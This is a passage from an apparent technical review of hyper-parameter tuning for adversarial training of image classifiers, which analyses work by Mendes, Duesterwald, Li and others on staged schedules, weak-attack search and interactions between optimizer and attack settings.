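Some of the 320 configurations with shared settings and the 2,560 with separate ones are duplicates. The adversarial phase's settings have no effect when it gets 0% of training, and the clean phase's settings have no effect when the adversarial phase gets 100%. Without the duplicates, there are 264 recipes with shared settings and 1,608 with separate ones, so using separate settings makes the search about six times as large rather than eight.

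Mendes and colleagues also varied the perturbation limit, the number of PGD steps in training (1, 5, 10 or 20, where one step means FGSM) and the number of epochs (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16). The limits were 2/255 and 4/255 on ImageNet, 4/255 and 8/255 on SVHN, and 8/255 and 12/255 on CIFAR-10. They report 19,208 configurations and about 50,000 GPU hours, or 2.6 hours per configuration. They describe the search as exhaustive, but multiplying the number of options for every setting gives 307,200 combinations. Either they counted runs differently or the search left out many combinations.

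### Comparing the best shared and separate settings

For the main comparison, every network trained for 16 epochs, with 30%, 50% or 70% of them in the adversarial phase. That is roughly 5, 8 or 11 adversarial epochs. For each network, limit and share, Mendes and colleagues found the lowest error with shared settings and the lowest error when the settings could differ, then calculated

$$\text{reduction} = \frac{E_{\text{shared}}-E_{\text{separate}}}{E_{\text{shared}}}\times 100\%.$$

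They did this for clean error, for robust error (the share of attacked images that the network misclassifies) and for the mean of the two. Across the 18 combinations, the average reduction was 9% for clean error, 5% for robust error and 6% for the mean. The largest reductions, about 30%, were for the ResNet-18 at the larger limit with the shortest adversarial phase.

These are relative reductions, so the change in accuracy depends on the starting error. If the best shared settings gave a robust error of 50%, a 5% reduction would raise robust accuracy by 2.5 points. If they gave a clean error of 10%, a 9% reduction would raise clean accuracy by 0.9 points.

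Each average also describes configurations that did best on one measure alone. The 9% applies when users pick the configuration with the lowest clean error and ignore robustness. Most users do adversarial training to gain robustness, so the 5% and 6% figures are more relevant to them.

The averages are geometric means, which give less weight to large values. If half the reductions were 2% and half were 18%, the ordinary mean would be 10% but the geometric mean would be only 6%. So separate settings may help a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others.

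### The 80% and 43% reductions

The paper's abstract gives much larger figures, with reductions of up to 80% in clean error and 43% in robust error. These come from a different comparison, in which someone has already run the clean phase with any of the settings on the grid and must either reuse those settings for the adversarial phase or choose new ones.

An invented example that varies only the learning rate shows how the same runs can produce both a small and a large figure. Each cell gives the final error for one combination of high or low learning rates in the two phases.

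| Clean phase | High rate in adversarial phase | Low rate in adversarial phase |
|---|---|---|
| High rate | 50% | 10% |
| Low rate | 30% | 11% |

The best shared setting is the low rate in both phases, with an error of 11%. The best combination overall is a high rate followed by a low one, with an error of 10%, so separate settings give a relative reduction of 9%. But for someone who has already used the high rate in the clean phase, switching to the low rate for the adversarial phase reduces the error by 80%, from 50% to 10%, while someone who started with the low rate gains nothing by switching.

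The 80% figure therefore measures how much damage a badly chosen shared setting can do. It has little relevance to someone who would have searched for good shared settings anyway. Some combinations on the grid are also extreme. With momentum $m$ and learning rate $r$, a steady gradient eventually moves the weights by $r/(1-m)$ times the gradient at each update. For the ResNet-50 this factor ranges from 0.1 to 10, so for the same gradient the largest steps are a hundred times the size of the smallest.

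Large gains were still common on one dataset, SVHN. Choosing new settings for the ResNet-18 there cut clean error by at least 50% in one case out of ten at a limit of 4/255, and by at least 65% at 8/255. Mendes and colleagues take this as a sign that the best adversarial settings depend on the limit. It could also mean that a stronger attack makes a bad setting more harmful without changing which setting is best.

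The comparison is useful for anyone who downloads a clean-trained network and continues with adversarial training. The settings used for clean training may be a poor choice for the second phase, even if they were the best ones for the first.

### Why the adversarial phase favoured gentler settings

Mendes and colleagues examined the ten largest error reductions and found that the better networks used lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. They suggest that large updates help the network converge quickly in the clean phase, when it has to learn the task from random weights. In the adversarial phase, the network already works and should need only small adjustments. This explanation is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, in which adversarial training changes the weights by a tiny fraction of their size, and with the very low learning rate Jeddi and colleagues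 used for fine-tuning.

The result for batch size fits this explanation less well, because a smaller batch means more updates per epoch. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch takes about 196 updates with batches of 256 and 391 with batches of 128. Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 while halving the batch size reduces the sum of the learning rates over an epoch from about 19.6 to 3.9. The total possible movement therefore falls fivefold, rather than the tenfold it would fall if the batch size stayed the same. The smaller batches also make each update noisier.

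Looking only at the ten largest reductions also makes the pattern more likely to appear. A reduction can be large only if reusing the clean settings gave a bad result. Since the grid has just two learning rates, the only possible change from the higher rate is to the lower one. The ten cases show that carrying over a high rate can be harmful, but not that the best configuration overall always lowers the rate.

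The gain could also have a simpler explanation, because lowering the learning rate partway through training often helps whether or not the images change. If the rate was constant within each phase, shared settings kept it constant for the whole run, while separate settings allowed a tenfold cut at the switch. Gupta and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for their joint and staged networks, but that schedule included cuts. A fair control would use one schedule with a cut for the whole run and vary whether the cut came before, at or after the switch. If the timing made no difference, the gain would come from the cut itself and not from tuning the phases separately.

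A preference for low rates is compatible with the finding of Gupta and colleagues that switching after a learning-rate cut hurts accuracy. The low rate in this grid is 0.01, ten times the rate they used for most of their late adversarial epochs. The network is also less likely to have settled after at most 11 clean epochs than theirs was after 100.

### What the comparison leaves uncertain

Separate settings include every shared setting as a special case, so on the same set of runs the best separate result can never be worse than the best shared one, and only the size of its advantage is in question. For a given network, limit and share of adversarial epochs, the grid has 64 configurations with shared settings and 512 when the settings can differ. Some of the advantage may be luck, because training the same network twice gives slightly different results, and the best of 512 runs tends to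 benefit more from this variation than the best of 64.

The size of this effect can be estimated roughly. If all the settings were equally good and the error varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the best of 512 runs would have an error about 0.35 points lower, on average, than the best of 64. That is a 3.5% reduction if the error is around 10%, but only 0.7% if it is around 50%. In practice some settings are much worse than others, so fewer runs have a realistic chance of being the best, and the effect is smaller. Luck could therefore explain part of the average gain in clean error, but it is unlikely to explain reductions of 30%.

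The advantage of separate settings also depends on being able to search the whole grid. At 2.6 GPU hours per configuration, the 320 shared configurations would take about 830 hours and the 2,560 separate ones about 6,700. If the user could run only 50 configurations, a search restricted to shared settings might find a better network, because it would cover more of its smaller grid. Mendes and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of search with equal compute. A compromise is to let only the learning rate differ between phases, which gives 640 configurations and may capture much of the benefit.

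The coarse grid could overstate the benefit of separate settings. If the clean phase works best at 0.1 and the adversarial phase at 0.01, a shared rate of 0.03 might do reasonably well in both, but the grid doesn't include it. But a finer grid would also let the separate settings improve, so the coarse grid could instead understate their benefit.

Sixteen epochs is also very short. Gupta and colleagues trained for 155, and Jeddi and colleagues trained for 200 clean epochs before 10 adversarial ones. Settings that make the network learn quickly have an advantage in a short run that may disappear in a longer one. Robust overfitting also has little time to develop. The best settings, and the benefit of choosing them separately for each phase, could therefore differ in a full-length run.

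Half the configurations at limits of 8/255 and 12/255 may have trained against an attack that could not reach the limit. They used a PGD step size of 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255. If the attack starts from the clean image and takes steps of fixed size, 20 steps can move a pixel by at most 5.1/255. A configuration with this step size could do well on clean images simply because the attack was weaker.

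### The all-adversarial runs

Mendes and colleagues excluded runs with no clean phase from the comparison because such runs have only one set of settings to tune. Their results therefore show how to tune a staged schedule, but not whether to use one. The public dataset does include runs with an adversarial share of 100%, so it could help answer that question, but no one seems to have published such an analysis.

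The experiment would have to match both the computation and the number of configurations. With twenty-step PGD and purely adversarial batches, an 8-epoch joint run takes as much computation as 8 × 21 = 168 clean epochs. A 16-epoch run that switches from clean to adversarial training halfway takes as much as 8 + 168 = 176, only about 5% more. Comparing these two runs would show whether a clean phase improves the network for almost the same computation.

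Matching the number of configurations matters because the grid has far more ways to tune a staged schedule than a joint one. For each limit and training length, there are 64 joint configurations, including those that mix clean images into every batch, and 64 staged ones with shared settings and a switch halfway. Comparing the best of each group would give both schedules the same number of chances to do well by luck. Allowing separate settings would raise the staged group to 512, giving it eight times as many chances as the joint group.

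A result after so few epochs wouldn't settle which schedule is better for a full-length run. But the experiment would tune the settings for each schedule separately, which few comparisons do.

### Using weak attacks to find good settings

Tuning takes a lot of compute because each trial normally requires training a network. Bayesian optimization reduces the number of trials by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using it to choose the next configuration. Multi-fidelity search also uses less compute for many of the trials, for example by training for fewer epochs, and uses their results to predict those of full runs.

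HyperBand, a popular method of this kind, gives many configurations a small budget and only the best a larger one. A simple version might train 16 configurations for one epoch, then restart the best eight for two epochs, the best four for four, the best two for eight and the best one for 16. That takes 80 epochs, compared with 256 for training all 16 configurations for 16 epochs each.

Tuning for adversarial training can also take less compute if trials use fewer PGD steps. Mendes and colleagues tested whether configurations that do well with a shorter attack also do well with 20-step PGD. On ImageNet, the correlation between the errors was above 95% for every shorter attack and both perturbation limits. On the other two datasets, it was above 80% with five or ten steps, and usually above 90%.

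FGSM was less reliable. On CIFAR-10 its correlation with 20-step PGD stayed above 90%, but on SVHN it was around 70% at a limit of 4/255 and fell as low as 53% at 8/255. Mendes and colleagues cite catastrophic overfitting as a cause. A search using only FGSM could reject settings that would work well with PGD in the final run.

Even a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the best configuration under a faster attack is also the best under 20-step PGD. Suppose five configurations have errors of 90%, 70%, 50%, 41% and 40% with 20-step PGD, and 91%, 72%, 52%, 40% and 42% with a faster attack. The correlation is above 99%, mostly because the bad configurations have much higher errors under both attacks, but the configuration with the lowest error under the faster attack is only second best under PGD. Trials with a faster attack are therefore safer for ruling out poor settings than for choosing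 between the last few candidates.

Averaged over the adversarial shares and batch mixtures on the grid, only about 31% of the training images are adversarial. The low-compute and high-compute versions of a run share the rest, which probably also raises the correlation. Weak attacks might be less informative in a search limited to purely adversarial training.

Training time fell by a smaller proportion than the number of steps. For the ResNet-50, replacing 20-step PGD reduced it by the following amounts.

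| Attack in the trial run | Largest reduction | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 47% | 28% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 66% | 42% |
| FGSM | 83% | 54% |

The median is lower because many configurations use few adversarial examples, so a cheaper attack has less to save.

Mendes and colleagues then added the number of PGD steps to taKG, an existing optimizer that can vary several kinds of budget at once. Before each trial, taKG estimates how much the trial would help identify the best full run and how much computation it would take, so it can start with short runs against weak attacks and use more computation on promising configurations. The search covered all nine hyper-parameters and aimed to minimize the mean of clean and robust error.

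They measured the speed-up by how quickly this method found a configuration as good as the one another optimizer had reached by the end of its search. Each optimizer ran 20 times with different random seeds.

| Compared with | ResNet-50, ImageNet, 2/255 | ResNet-18, SVHN, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| taKG varying only the epochs | 1.28 times faster | 2.1 times faster |
| HyperBand | 1.97 times faster | 3.7 times faster |
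| Bayesian optimization with full runs only | 2.45 times faster | 5.4 times faster |

The comparison with the version of taKG that varies only the epochs is the best measure of the new idea, because the optimizer is otherwise the same. On CIFAR-10 at 12/255, the new method needed 22 hours instead of 32, a saving of 31% (the paper says about 40%). Varying only the PGD steps worked worse than varying only the epochs, so weak attacks are a useful addition to short runs but not a replacement for them.

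The largest speed-up came on SVHN at 8/255, where FGSM had the weakest correlation with the full attack. One possible reason is that taKG can also use five- and ten-step attacks, which were much more reliable there. It can also learn from the results how much to trust each kind of trial. A simpler search that ranked every configuration by FGSM alone would lack these protections.

All the optimizers chose from runs that Mendes and colleagues had already completed. This made it practical to repeat each search 20 times, but it limited the optimizers to the few values on the grid. In an ordinary search, the learning rate can take any value, and the optimizer has to distinguish between settings that give very similar results. The speed-up could be smaller in such a search, especially near the end, when errors in the low-compute trials matter most.

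The 2024 version included plans for a complete tuning framework based on attacks that take little compute. Mendes's September 2025 publication list includes a doctoral thesis on the efficiency and trustworthiness of neural networks and several later papers on how well networks estimate their own uncertainty, but no separate paper on such a framework.

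## Sensitivity studies: do attack settings and optimizer settings depend on each other

With 20 candidate settings for the attack and 20 for the optimizer, tuning the optimizer first and then the attack takes 40 training runs, while trying every combination takes 400. The shorter search is safe only if the best attack settings don't depend on the optimizer settings.

The invented grids below show robust accuracy for two learning rates and three training limits. All the networks face the same test attack.

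| Version | Learning rate | Limit 6/255 | Limit 8/255 | Limit 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0.01 | 42% | 46% | 44% |
| No interaction | 0.1 | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Interaction | 0.01 | 42% | 46% | 49% |
| Interaction | 0.1 | 47% | 45% | 38% |

Without interaction, the higher rate adds 4 points at every limit, so a team can tune the two settings in either order and reach 50%. With interaction, a team that starts at 6/255 picks the rate of 0.1. The other limits are worse at that rate, so the team stops at 47% and misses the 49% that requires changing both settings. A joint search is necessary when the interaction changes which value is best, but not when it changes only the size of an effect.

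### Training limit and batch mixture

In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Duesterwald and colleagues varied two attack settings: the training limit and the share of adversarial examples per batch. They tested five limits and ten shares, from 10% to 100%, on a small network for MNIST and a ResNet-32 for SVHN. They trained each of the 50 combinations ten times and averaged the results.

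Every network was tested against PGD at one fixed perturbation limit, 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 (about 8/255) for SVHN. A search over training limits needs a fixed test like this, because testing each network only at its own training limit would favour the smallest limit, where attacks are weak and easy to resist.

Robust accuracy rose with both the adversarial share of the batch and the perturbation limit up to a point, then fell sharply. On MNIST it fell when the whole batch was adversarial and the limit was 0.3 or more, and on SVHN the fall was more pronounced. Duesterwald and colleagues attribute the fall to the networks' limited capacity, because another group had trained a wider ResNet on SVHN with purely adversarial batches and a limit of 0.047. They also take the diagonal slope of the accuracy surface as a sign that the two settings interact. Two independent effects would also produce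 a diagonal slope, so the collapse when both settings are high is better evidence of an interaction.

The most robust region of the grid differed between datasets, and Duesterwald and colleagues conclude that no single setting suits every case. The network changed along with the dataset, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the difference.

They then searched for the most robust network whose clean accuracy stayed within a budget $\beta$ of a clean-trained network's:

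$$\text{Acc}_{\text{adversarial}} > \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \beta.$$

The clean-trained networks had 99.8% clean accuracy on MNIST and 99.3% on SVHN. These are the best results of a 50-trial grid search.

| Dataset | Budget | Training limit | Adversarial share | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 0.49 | 86% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| MNIST | 1.6 points | 0.22 | 49% | 98.0% | 92.7% |
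| SVHN | None | 0.049 | 48% | 70.9% | 40.0% |
| SVHN | 14 points | 0.032 | 22% | 85.6% | 38.3% |

On SVHN, accepting a 1.7-point drop in robust accuracy raised clean accuracy by 14.7 points, but this required changing both settings. Without a budget, the best training limit was well above the test limit on both datasets, so matching the two is not always best.

The searches covered a grid of 900 points, the same size as the surface that Duesterwald and colleagues had interpolated from their 50 trained combinations. If the accuracies in the searches came from that surface instead of newly trained networks, some of the smaller peaks may be artifacts of the interpolation.

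### Attack settings and the optimizer

Duesterwald and colleagues varied only the attack and the batch mixture. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 ten times with each combination of settings and counted the runs in which accuracy was at least 8 points higher under ten-step PGD than under Square Attack. Square Attack uses no gradients, so a gap that large means the network's gradients are misleading PGD, which then overstates the network's robustness. In their paper, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty term in the TRADES loss, not the accuracy budget.

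| Learning rate, batch size | Failures at β = 1 | Failures at β = 3 | Failures at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 128 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.1, 256 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.1, 512 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.05, 128 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.01, 128 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A penalty weight of $\beta = 3$ is safe with large batches or a low learning rate, but fails every time when small batches are combined with a high learning rate. A team that chose $\beta = 3$ with batches of 512 and later moved to batches of 128 would get a much weaker network than expected. The number of failures at $\beta = 3$ rises roughly with the learning rate divided by the batch size. This ratio is the same for the settings in the second and fourth rows, which had 7 and 10 failures.

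These runs kept the learning rate constant, unlike most recipes. When Li and colleagues cut it at epochs 100 and 150, with batches of 256, none of the three runs at $\beta = 3$ failed, though all three at $\beta = 1$ still did. On CIFAR-10 without the cuts, only one of six runs failed even at $\beta = 1$. The interaction is real, but it may not appear when a standard recipe is used on an easy dataset.

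In other cases, attack and optimizer settings hardly interact. Teymourian and colleagues varied the batch size on CIFAR-10 for two one-step training methods, their own SORA and the older N-FGSM, which adds strong random noise before its step. They measured robust accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Method | Batch 32 | Batch 64 | Batch 128 | Batch 256 | Batch 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 46.0% | 48.2% | 48.7% | 47.8% | 46.9% |
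| SORA | 46.4% | 48.3% | 48.6% | 47.9% | 47.0% |

The two rows are almost identical, so someone could tune the batch size with either method and reuse it for the other. But both methods are noisy one-step attacks, and a multi-step attack might behave differently.

### Basic settings that reorder published methods

Even settings that don't interact with the attack can spoil a comparison if they differ between methods. The 21 methods listed in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* used learning rates from 0.01 to 0.3, batch sizes from 32 to 256, and between 30 and 300 epochs. They also used three values of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at every update.

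Weight decay mattered most. With ordinary PGD training of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.4% to 52.2%. Clean accuracy stayed between 85.9% and 86.1%, so a team that tunes weight decay in a clean phase and then freezes it would have almost nothing to guide the choice. Smaller values made the network learn faster at first and overfit sooner, but cutting the learning rate before overfitting began did not close the gap in robustness.

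The next table compares ordinary PGD training with TRADES on the same architecture, again under AutoAttack.

| Method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 48.7% | 52.2% |
| TRADES | 50.9% | 53.8% |

TRADES is better at both weight decay values. But the original TRADES code used 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for PGD training, so comparing the two as published would put PGD training ahead by more than a percentage point. *Bag of Tricks* reports that a larger TRADES network, with only the weight decay changed, reached 54.4% and surpassed every method then on the AutoAttack leaderboard that used no extra data.

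Batch size matters mainly through the learning rate. Increasing the batch from 128 to 512 lowered the WideResNet's accuracy under PGD from 56.6% to 50.2% when the learning rate stayed at 0.1, but only to 55.5% when the rate rose in proportion. So the two settings need tuning together, whatever the attack settings. The learning-rate schedule mattered less. Raising the rate gradually over the first 10 to 20 epochs changed accuracy under AutoAttack by less than half a point.

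### What this means for comparing schedules

Let $R(s,h)$ be the robust accuracy of schedule $s$ with settings $h$. An experiment that uses one set of hyper-parameters, $h_0$, for both schedules measures

$$R(\text{staged},h_0)-R(\text{joint},h_0),$$

whereas someone choosing a schedule wants to know

$$\max_h R(\text{staged},h)-\max_h R(\text{joint},h).$$

Changing a setting leaves the gap between two schedules the same if it adds the same amount to both. Weight decay nearly does this for TRADES and PGD training, where the gap was 2.2 points at one value and 1.6 at the other. A comparison that holds a setting fixed can therefore still be valid even if that setting has a large effect. Comparisons between numbers from different papers are unreliable, because weight decay alone can change results by 3 points, which is more than most of the differences between schedules.

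If $h_0$ is the best choice for the joint schedule, the experiment can only underrate the staged schedule, which might do better with other hyper-parameters. Gupta and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for both arms, so their result could have this bias. If $h_0$ suits neither schedule, the experiment could underrate or overrate the staged one.

The best settings probably depend somewhat on the schedule. On ImageNet, heavy data augmentation helped after clean training but could make training from random weights collapse. In the grid experiment, separate settings for the two phases also improved results, and the hinge points of a ramp need their own tuning. The best weight decay might depend on the schedule too, because small values lead to overfitting and a short adversarial phase leaves less time for it, but no one seems to have tested this. Running both schedules at three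 learning rates and three weight decays would take 18 runs and show whether the better schedule depends on these settings.

### When the best learning rate depends on the attacker

The optimizer settings can also depend on which attack the defender expects. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) studied attackers who can't see inside the network. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial images on their own networks and hopes the images also fool the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target many slightly different images and learns from its answers. The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and at most 500 queries per image.

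| Learning rate | Clean | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |

Low learning rates help against transferred images and high ones against queries. Zimmer and Karame attribute both trends to smoothness. A high rate produces a network whose loss changes gently with the input, so an attacker needs a larger change to cross the decision boundary. But the attacker's own networks are usually smooth too, so their gradients point in similar directions to the target's. Training the target at a low rate breaks this similarity. The attacker's ten networks all used default settings, including a rate of 0.1, so an attacker who trained with a lower rate might get better results than those in the table.

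The tuned networks were trained on clean images, without adversarial training, and an attacker with access to their gradients would probably defeat them easily. Zimmer and Karame used adversarially trained networks only for comparison. After a search over 100 configurations for the best compromise, their single network had 87% clean accuracy, 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. An adversarially trained network had 86%, 69% and 68%.

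Adversarial training changes the smoothness of the loss directly, so the learning rate may matter less in an adversarial phase, or in a different way. The result therefore does not show which learning rate to use there. Researchers still need to choose the test attack before tuning, because a search that measured only transfer attacks would pick a learning rate that makes the network more vulnerable to query attacks.

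### Attacks that adjust themselves during training

Some methods avoid tuning part of the attack by adjusting it as the network changes. Researchers used reinforcement learning to set step sizes as early as 2021. Teymourian and colleagues use a simpler rule in SORA, which sets the largest step for the next batch to

$$\alpha = \min\left(2\varepsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-v}\right)$$

when $v$ is below 1, and to $2\varepsilon$ otherwise. The value $v$ is a running average that compares the slope of the loss after the step with its slope before. If the loss is a straight line, $v$ is 1 and the step takes its full size. At a limit of 8/255 the full size is 16/255. If the slope halves on the way, $v$ is 0.5 and the step shrinks to about 10/255. Each pixel then moves by a random amount up to this size.

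On CIFAR-10, the rule almost always chose the largest step. On PathMNIST, a dataset of bowel tissue images, it kept changing the step, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.5%, compared with less than 2% for N-FGSM and another one-step method at their published settings. Removing the rule lowered accuracy under PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%.

The rule's own settings interact on one dataset but not on the other. The table shows the effect of changing the 0.02 in the formula and the cap of $2\varepsilon$. Each cell gives accuracy under ten-step PGD for caps of $1.5\varepsilon$, $2\varepsilon$ and $2.5\varepsilon$.

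| Numerator | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 45.2%, 48.3%, 49.3% | 43.0%, 44.0%, 44.0% |
| 0.02 | 45.7%, 48.7%, 49.4% | 43.6%, 45.6%, 44.5% |
| 0.05 | 45.2%, 48.5%, 49.6% | 46.9%, 19.9%, 25.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the numerator makes no real difference, and the largest cap always gives the best robustness. The combination that works best on CIFAR-10 (bottom row) gives only 25.6% on PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues used the same attack settings for all their datasets but chose a different learning-rate schedule for the medical images, so the optimizer still needs tuning with their method.

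Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, adjust the perturbation limit for each image. They first raised the limit to 16/255 for one quarter of each batch at a time. This caused catastrophic overfitting when applied to the quarter that the network classified least confidently, but not when applied to images it classified confidently. Their method therefore uses limits of up to 12/255 for images classified with high confidence and as low as 4/255 for those classified with low confidence.

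With Zhao and colleagues' default values and a batch of 128, the formula changes the perturbation limit mainly for about eight images at each end of the ranking and leaves the rest at 8/255. Doubling the batch without changing the threshold would halve the share of images affected. The formula therefore makes an attack setting, the perturbation limit, depend on an optimizer setting, the batch size, although Zhao and colleagues kept the batch size and the other optimizer settings fixed in their main comparison.

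*Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) makes each weight update account for how the attack will respond, but still fixes the perturbation limit in advance, at 10/255. *HERCULES* (2026) describes several searches for robust architectures, including RobNet, which gives candidate networks a few epochs of adversarial training before testing them, and WsrNAS, which looks for networks that resist a range of attack strengths. *NERO-Net* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to design robust convolutional networks. Each of these methods automates one part of the problem. A search over the architecture, the attack and the optimizer together would be much larger, and there seems to be no published example at full scale.

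### Choosing the wrong winner

A larger search also has more chances to find a network that only looks robust. Li and colleagues report two runs that differed only in their random seed. The first had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, while the second had 28.7% under PGD and 10.4% under AutoAttack. The second also had higher clean accuracy, so anyone choosing by clean accuracy and PGD would have picked it, even though its accuracy under AutoAttack was about half that of the first.

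The same thing can happen when choosing settings. These are their averages for TRADES on CIFAR-100 with cuts in the learning rate. The last two columns show the mean of clean and robust accuracy, which ranks networks the same way as the mean error that Mendes and colleagues minimised.

| β | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Mean using PGD | Mean using AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7% | 28.8% | 4.8% | 45.8% | 33.8% |
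| 3 | 58.6% | 28.5% | 22.9% | 43.5% | 40.7% |
| 6 | 55.7% | 29.4% | 24.4% | 42.6% | 40.1% |

A search that used PGD would select $\beta = 1$, which gives almost no robustness under AutoAttack. Running AutoAttack in every trial would take too much computation, but a team can run it on the best few candidates, or add Square Attack to catch misleading gradients. Li and colleagues instead monitor FOSC, the measure of how close an attack is to converging, and reject any checkpoint where it rises above a threshold. They also add random noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch, which restored accuracy under AutoAttack to 20.0% in runs that would otherwise have averaged 12.9%.

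Tuning on the test images causes a different error, even with a strong attack. Researchers sometimes run slow attacks on only 1,000 images, which gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of about 1.6 points. If 50 configurations were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about 3.6 points too high on average, or about 1.1 points with 10,000 images. The real excess is smaller because the same images tend to be hard for every network. Picking the best epoch of a run by its test accuracy increases the excess further.

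Duesterwald and colleagues set aside 12,000 images for tuning and reported results on separate test images. On MNIST, their network with a budget of 1.6 points of clean accuracy lost 1.8 points on the test set. A small miss like this is normal when settings are chosen on one set of images and tested on another, and tuning on the test set would have hidden it.
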